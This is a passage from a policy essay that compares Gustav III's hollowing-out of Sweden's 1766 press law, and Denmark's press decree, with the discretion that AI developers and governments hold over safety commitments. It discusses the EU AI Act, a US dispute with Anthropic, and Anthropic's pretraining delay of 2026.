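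When the state can punish a company for keeping a safety commitment, other developers may have a reason to drop theirs. Suppose dropping a promise would cost a developer 100 in lost trust and staff, while keeping it would cost a government contract worth 60. If the developer cares only about money, it keeps the promise. But if the government adds a penalty worth 80, keeping the promise costs 140, and the developer drops it.

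The developer could do so quietly, by keeping its published ban on mass surveillance while accepting the customer's view of what counts as mass surveillance. This would meet the second condition for hollowing out, because the customer, whom the ban exists to restrain, would gain the power to judge its own conduct. The developer would also avoid the embarrassment of a public retreat. State pressure can therefore make developers more likely to weaken commitments in the ways that are hardest to detect.

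Anthropic went to court instead, and other developers could see the consequences. Conner notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified military systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, and he is sure that OpenAI had taken note. The timing alone does not show what OpenAI would otherwise have agreed to.

The appeals court's reasoning could cause trouble beyond this dispute. A developer needs some continuing influence over its models to correct dangerous behaviour or withdraw access from someone who misuses them, and its safety framework may depend on that influence. If courts treat that influence as a security risk, a developer that wants government business has reason to give some of it up.

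But the litigation shows an important difference from Sweden after the coup, where the king himself decided whether the 1766 Act still applied. An American court has ruled against the government in a case about its own conduct, and another judge dissented from a ruling in the government's favour. The Pentagon has considerable discretion, but judges outside its control can still review how it uses that discretion.

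### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a published law of 2024, gives a public authority power over AI developers. It has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since 2 August 2025. Developers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, they must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

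Independent experts wrote a code of practice explaining how developers can meet these duties, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the law and show in another way that it does.

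Under the safety chapter, each signatory writes its own safety framework and decides what level of risk is acceptable, as it already did under the Seoul commitments. But it must also send the framework to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model. The Commission can then reject the signatory's judgement, which no one could do under the earlier pledges.

The Commission said that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help them comply. It could do little else, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. In June 2026, for example, it had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos, as PPC Land reports. Since August it has been able to demand information, test models itself and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent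 of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to meet the duties for models that were on the market before those duties began.

These powers leave the Commission considerable discretion. It alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models and can decide whom to investigate first. It also wants to strengthen Europe's AI industry, which could make it reluctant to impose large fines. Weak enforcement would count as hollowing out only if a developer had gained influence over the Commission's decisions about that developer's models.

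Other bodies limit the Commission's choices in ways that have no equivalent in the American framework.

| | Who decides | Who can check the decision |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | The NSA director decides which models it covers; officials and developers choose partners | Very few outsiders, because the framework and the list of partners are secret |
| US export-control letter | The Commerce Department | The courts, though the letter takes effect first |
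| US supply-chain designation | The Pentagon, for the designation upheld in September | The courts |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | The European Commission, under a published law | The EU's Court of Justice |

The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission may adjust the computing threshold for systemic risk on its own initiative, but either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change. The Commission cannot rewrite the duties without the approval of both.

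In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026, but companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. The proposal would not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

The Commission's draft would have given it some control over when the high-risk rules took effect. They would have applied after the Commission decided that the standards and other support were adequate, or by final deadlines if it never did. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. In May 2026 their negotiators settled on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

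Both versions postponed protection, and the difference between them may not matter to someone whom a faulty hiring system rejects in 2027. But it affects whom companies would have to persuade to extend the delay. Under the Commission's draft, they could have lobbied a single body to find the standards inadequate for a few more months. With fixed dates, they would have to persuade Parliament and the Council to amend the law again, in public.

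## Whether the Swedish case supports the conclusion about AI

Anyone who cites Gustav III's press law as a warning about AI commitments relies on an argument with four premises:

1. In Sweden, a safeguard kept most of its text but lost its effect because the party it restrained gained discretion over it.
2. AI commitments give similar discretion to developers or governments.
3. Developers and governments have reasons to use that discretion as the king did.
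4. No other check is strong enough to stop them.

If all of this is true, developers or governments can hollow out AI commitments in the same way.

If "can" means only that this is possible, the argument hardly needs the premises about motives and checks. But people usually cite a precedent because they think something is likely to happen again, and supporting that claim requires all four premises. Swedish history is direct evidence only for the premise about Sweden.

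### Whether force or discretion silenced the Swedish press

The coup of 1772 could also explain what happened in Sweden, since political pamphlets nearly vanished before Gustav III rewrote the Act. If pamphleteers were afraid of the king's soldiers, his control over the meaning of a statute explains little, and the precedent is about coups and applies poorly to AI developers, which have no armies.

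Fear of soldiers probably explains the initial silence better than the silence of the next twenty years, when writers and printers also had to fear the king's ordinances. The coup gave the king discretion over the press, which helped to make the silence last.

The evidence for this reading is thin. In his study of Swedish printing, Nordin writes that historians know more about how the old censorship worked than about how press freedom did. The reply also does not fully answer the objection. Gustav III had already removed or won over nearly everyone who could have resisted his view of the law, so the Swedish case shows what a ruler can do with discretion when almost nobody can oppose him.

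### Denmark's press freedom by decree

Denmark-Norway gained press freedom at almost the same time but in a very different way. King Christian VII was mentally ill, and his German physician, Johann Friedrich Struensee, became the country's real ruler. Langen and Stjernfelt (2022), in *The World's First Full Press Freedom*, describe the complete abandonment of censorship as Struensee's first decree, issued on 14 September 1770 without preparation or exceptions. According to *Clear and Present Danger*, a podcast from the American free-speech organisation FIRE, he issued 1,800 orders and edicts in sixteen months, so press freedom was one of many things he decided quickly.

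Denmark was an absolute monarchy where people had previously printed almost no political opinion. Nordin, using Langen and Stjernfelt's research, gives a total of 571 pamphlets up to May 1773, or about 18 a month. Sweden produced roughly 8 political pamphlets a month in its years of freedom, but the two collections used different criteria, so the comparison is rough.

Critics soon used the new freedom to attack Struensee. On 7 October 1771 he issued a supplementary order that banned writings contrary to general law and made either the author or the printer responsible for the contents. Nordin judges that this left the Danish press about as free as Sweden's. A coup removed Struensee in January 1772, and his enemies had him executed. The government formally restricted the press in October 1773.

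| | Sweden | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the rule | The Riksdag, after eleven months of committee work | Struensee, without preparation |
| Limits in the original text | A list of offences | None |
| First formal narrowing | April 1774, after more than seven years | October 1771, after nearly thirteen months |
| Who narrowed it | A king who had seized the power to do so | Struensee himself |
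| Later history | Constitutional protection from 1809 | Prior censorship again from 1814 |

Struensee's decree had the widest possible wording but lasted the shortest time, because he could simply issue another. To that extent, its origin in one man's will mattered more than its wording. But the Swedish Act, which a committee had drafted carefully and three Estates had voted for, did not survive a coup either. By the end of 1771 the two countries had similar rules with very different origins, and in both a change of ruler in 1772 was enough to end the period of open debate. The power to amend the rules seems to have mattered most. A rule that comes from one man is fragile mainly because he already has that power, whereas Gustav III first had to take it from the Riksdag.

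The law's origin may have mattered more later on. When the Swedes deposed their king in 1809, the Riksdag could return to principles that an earlier Riksdag had worked out. Denmark had no such law to revive, and its government brought back prior censorship in 1814. But Denmark was still an absolute monarchy, which may explain the difference just as well. Nordin notes that research comparing the two countries would be valuable, and little exists.

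Danish officials also used their discretion to give writers more freedom than the law promised, interpreting restrictive press laws liberally between 1784 and 1799. Writers had gained no right to this leniency, and the government ended it in 1799 with considerable new restrictions. Nordin's figures for new periodicals clearly show the effect.

### Promises that developers could always change

A developer's safety framework resembles Struensee's decree more than the 1766 Act, because its author can narrow it openly. This is a serious problem for the claim that AI commitments involve "similar" discretion. Gustav III took his discretion from other people, while developers had theirs from the day they made their pledges. The four-part test for a hollowed-out safeguard requires a party to gain power, so developers do not meet it by keeping a power they already had.

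The objection is correct about most voluntary commitments, so the conclusion has to change. Developers can make these commitments worthless, but usually by weakening or withdrawing them, as Struensee did, rather than by the Swedish method. People may still lose something when that happens. Danish writers published freely for a year under a rule that its author could revoke at any time, and they were worse off when he narrowed it.

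The Swedish method becomes possible once someone outside the company has a power the company could acquire. A developer that gained influence over the decisions of California's attorney general or the European Commission would be closer to the king's position.

Another difference is that the 1766 Act protected citizens from the state, while a safety framework limits the company that wrote it. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that a person bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. On this view, a safety framework was never a restraint, and comparing it with a statute makes no sense.

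Hobbes's argument works better for a private resolution than for a promise, since normally only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Developers' frameworks are more than resolutions, because developers made their pledges to governments, published the frameworks for everyone to read, and got goodwill and recruits in return. But none of the people who received these promises can refuse to release a developer, and in practice the developer doesn't have to ask. Hobbes is therefore closer to the truth about voluntary frameworks than about the ones that California can enforce.

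The people a safeguard protects may also find it hard to tell whether it still works, and in this respect AI commitments are easier to weaken in practice than a press law. A Swedish author whose printer turned him away knew that he had lost something, even if he could not prove why. Someone who might one day die from a biological weapon has no comparable experience from which to judge whether a developer's threshold for helping to make one is strict or lax.

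Developers can also object that they need discretion because technical rules go out of date. A judge in 1790 could still have applied a ban on insulting officials that the Riksdag wrote in 1766, but a test of an AI model may be useless after a year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the slowness of political institutions with the speed of AI progress. In four years, models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, he writes. A threshold that only a legislature could change would often be wrong.

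This is a good reason for somebody to have discretion, but that discretion can be limited to making a rule stricter. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and that a government agency be able to lengthen this period substantially. Officials who can lengthen the wait but not shorten it can adapt the rule without weakening it. This approach would suit waiting periods and reporting deadlines, but not every rule, since some thresholds turn out to be too strict and a test that constantly raises false alarms should be dropped.

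The hardest decisions, such as whether to block a model, would still require judgement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) accepts that disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he sees "many huge problems" with letting a government make these calls but still prefers that to trusting the companies.

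### What Anthropic did with its discretion in November 2026

Developers have some reason to loosen their commitments. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. In September, the political scientist David Karpf went further in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". He observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

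Two months later Anthropic used its discretion to restrain itself. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). More than 100 technical employees moved from teams working on more capable models to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*).

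No law or published policy forced Anthropic to delay, so the delay disproves the claim that a party with discretion over its own restraints will always loosen them. Gustav III never did anything comparable, and his supplementary ordinance of 1780 extended his control over printers.

How much the pause achieved depends on what one measures. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated how much the pause would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland gives a median of 2 to 3 days and thinks this is slightly too low. On this estimate, the delay is only about 5 to 7 per cent of the 42-day pause, largely because Anthropic's other research continues.

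Both assessments could be right, since a company can lose ground to its rivals without gaining the world much time. The estimate also leaves out the main benefit Anthropic was hoping for. If the company uses the six weeks to protect its next model from theft, that could matter far more than a delay of two or three days. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the work succeeded.

Anthropic adopted a second restraint at the same time. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's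 latest forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. The comparison assumes the danger is close, which Amodei would dispute. But even if the danger is more distant, Anthropic chose the length of the wait, calls it an experiment and decides which of its models advance the frontier.

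The delay is also weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if restraint became very expensive. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news, eleven days after its stock market debut. One day's trading proves little, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But if they did welcome the delay, Anthropic has not yet had to choose between satisfying its investors and being cautious.

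Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. Until it does, the public is in much the same position as Danish writers were from 1784 until 1799, when officials stopped giving them more than the law required.

Governments' motives are closer to the king's. Gustav III wanted control over the press and a reputation for liberality, and a government may want power over AI companies without the political backlash from regulating them. The American government's secret "voluntary" framework is consistent with that motive, but also with a sincere worry about hacking. The premise about motives is therefore true in a modest form, since developers and governments have reasons both to misuse their discretion and not to. We cannot learn from the Swedish case which reasons will usually prevail.

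### Rivals, staff, customers and courts

AI developers have competitors, whereas Gustav III had none who could offer Swedes a better press law. Amodei thinks competition can strengthen safety through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic has hired many people who were drawn by one of its responsible practices. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

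Competition for staff probably works best for encouraging practices that job candidates can see from outside, such as publishing a safety framework or admitting independent evaluators. Candidates can't see whether a company judged honestly that its latest model fell short of a threshold. Competition may therefore reward companies for having the right documents even if the documents have little effect.

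Current employees can see much more, and they are costly to replace. The July statement shows that many of them are worried. But they asked the American government to support international tools for slowing AI progress, because they doubted that any one company would slow down alone. Staff can leave or embarrass a management that breaks its word, but they seem less able to hold it to a promise that its competitors have not made.

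Customers have a weaker interest in the most important safeguards. A business that buys access to a model benefits from its abilities, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The business may even prefer a model with fewer restrictions. In Sweden, commercial interests favored a freer press, since printers and booksellers could earn money from it. Nordin credits market forces and fresh political memories with making the suppression of the press short-lived. AI companies earn money by releasing models, so the market is less likely to help restore a lost safeguard.

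Courts are the most important check that Gustav III did not face. The Svea Court of Appeal asked him what the law was, whereas American judges have ruled against the US government in its dispute with Anthropic. Courts can do less about a developer's safety framework, because even California's law lets a developer write a lenient one.

The claim that no check is strong enough is the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic's delay came when, as Nolan notes, the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Amodei says that the company acted on its own initiative, and nobody outside it can tell how much the criticism contributed. Still, such public pressure might restrain developers fairly often without appearing in a court record. Nobody has shown whether the existing checks will hold when a developer has a great deal to gain.

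Some checks may also work too slowly. Swedes restored press freedom, but only 35 years after the 1774 Act. The same delay could do far more damage with AI, because a country that can recover from a generation of self-censorship might not recover from a single AI catastrophe.

### What one case can establish

A single case can prove that something is possible, and the 1774 Act proves that a ruler can leave most of a law's wording in place and still reverse its protection. The surviving documents also show that Gustav III did this by reversing the general rule, letting officials judge whether a pamphlet was useful, and frightening the printers. Knowing these steps is more useful than knowing the outcome, because one can look for them elsewhere.

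AI commitments share only some of the steps in the Swedish case. OpenAI decides whether its own models have crossed a threshold, which resembles the power of the Swedish officials. A company applying its own framework has no obvious equivalent of the frightened printer, although developers that fear the American government may behave a little like one. The Swedish case therefore supports the conclusion about AI mainly where the steps match.

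One case cannot establish how often something happens. A historian might draw one case at random from a complete list of safeguards whose restrained parties gained discretion over them, and find that the restrained party hollowed it out. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of safeguards hollowed out would then run from 2.5 to 100 per cent, so the finding would be consistent with almost any share.

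The Swedish case is weaker evidence than a randomly chosen case would be, because people tell the story for what the king did. Suppose that parties with such discretion hollow out 90 per cent of safeguards under one theory and 10 per cent under another. If we drew a safeguard at random and found it hollowed out, that would favour the first theory by nine to one. But a writer who looks for a hollowed-out safeguard will find one whichever theory is true, so finding it doesn't support either theory over the other.

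The political scientist Barbara Geddes described this problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars who studied a few fast-growing economies had concluded that suppressing trade unions helped countries grow. When Geddes looked at a much larger group of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, the connection largely disappeared.

Denmark provides a second case, but it adds only a little evidence about how often discretion ruins a safeguard. It is a neighbouring kingdom in the same decade, and Struensee restricted the press openly, so it is not another example of a safeguard that stayed on paper but lost its force. The liberal years after 1784 do show that officials with discretion over the press sometimes used it generously. To estimate the frequency, a researcher would need many more cases, including rules that kept working after the restrained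 party gained power over them. Such rules are harder to find because historians have less reason to write about them.
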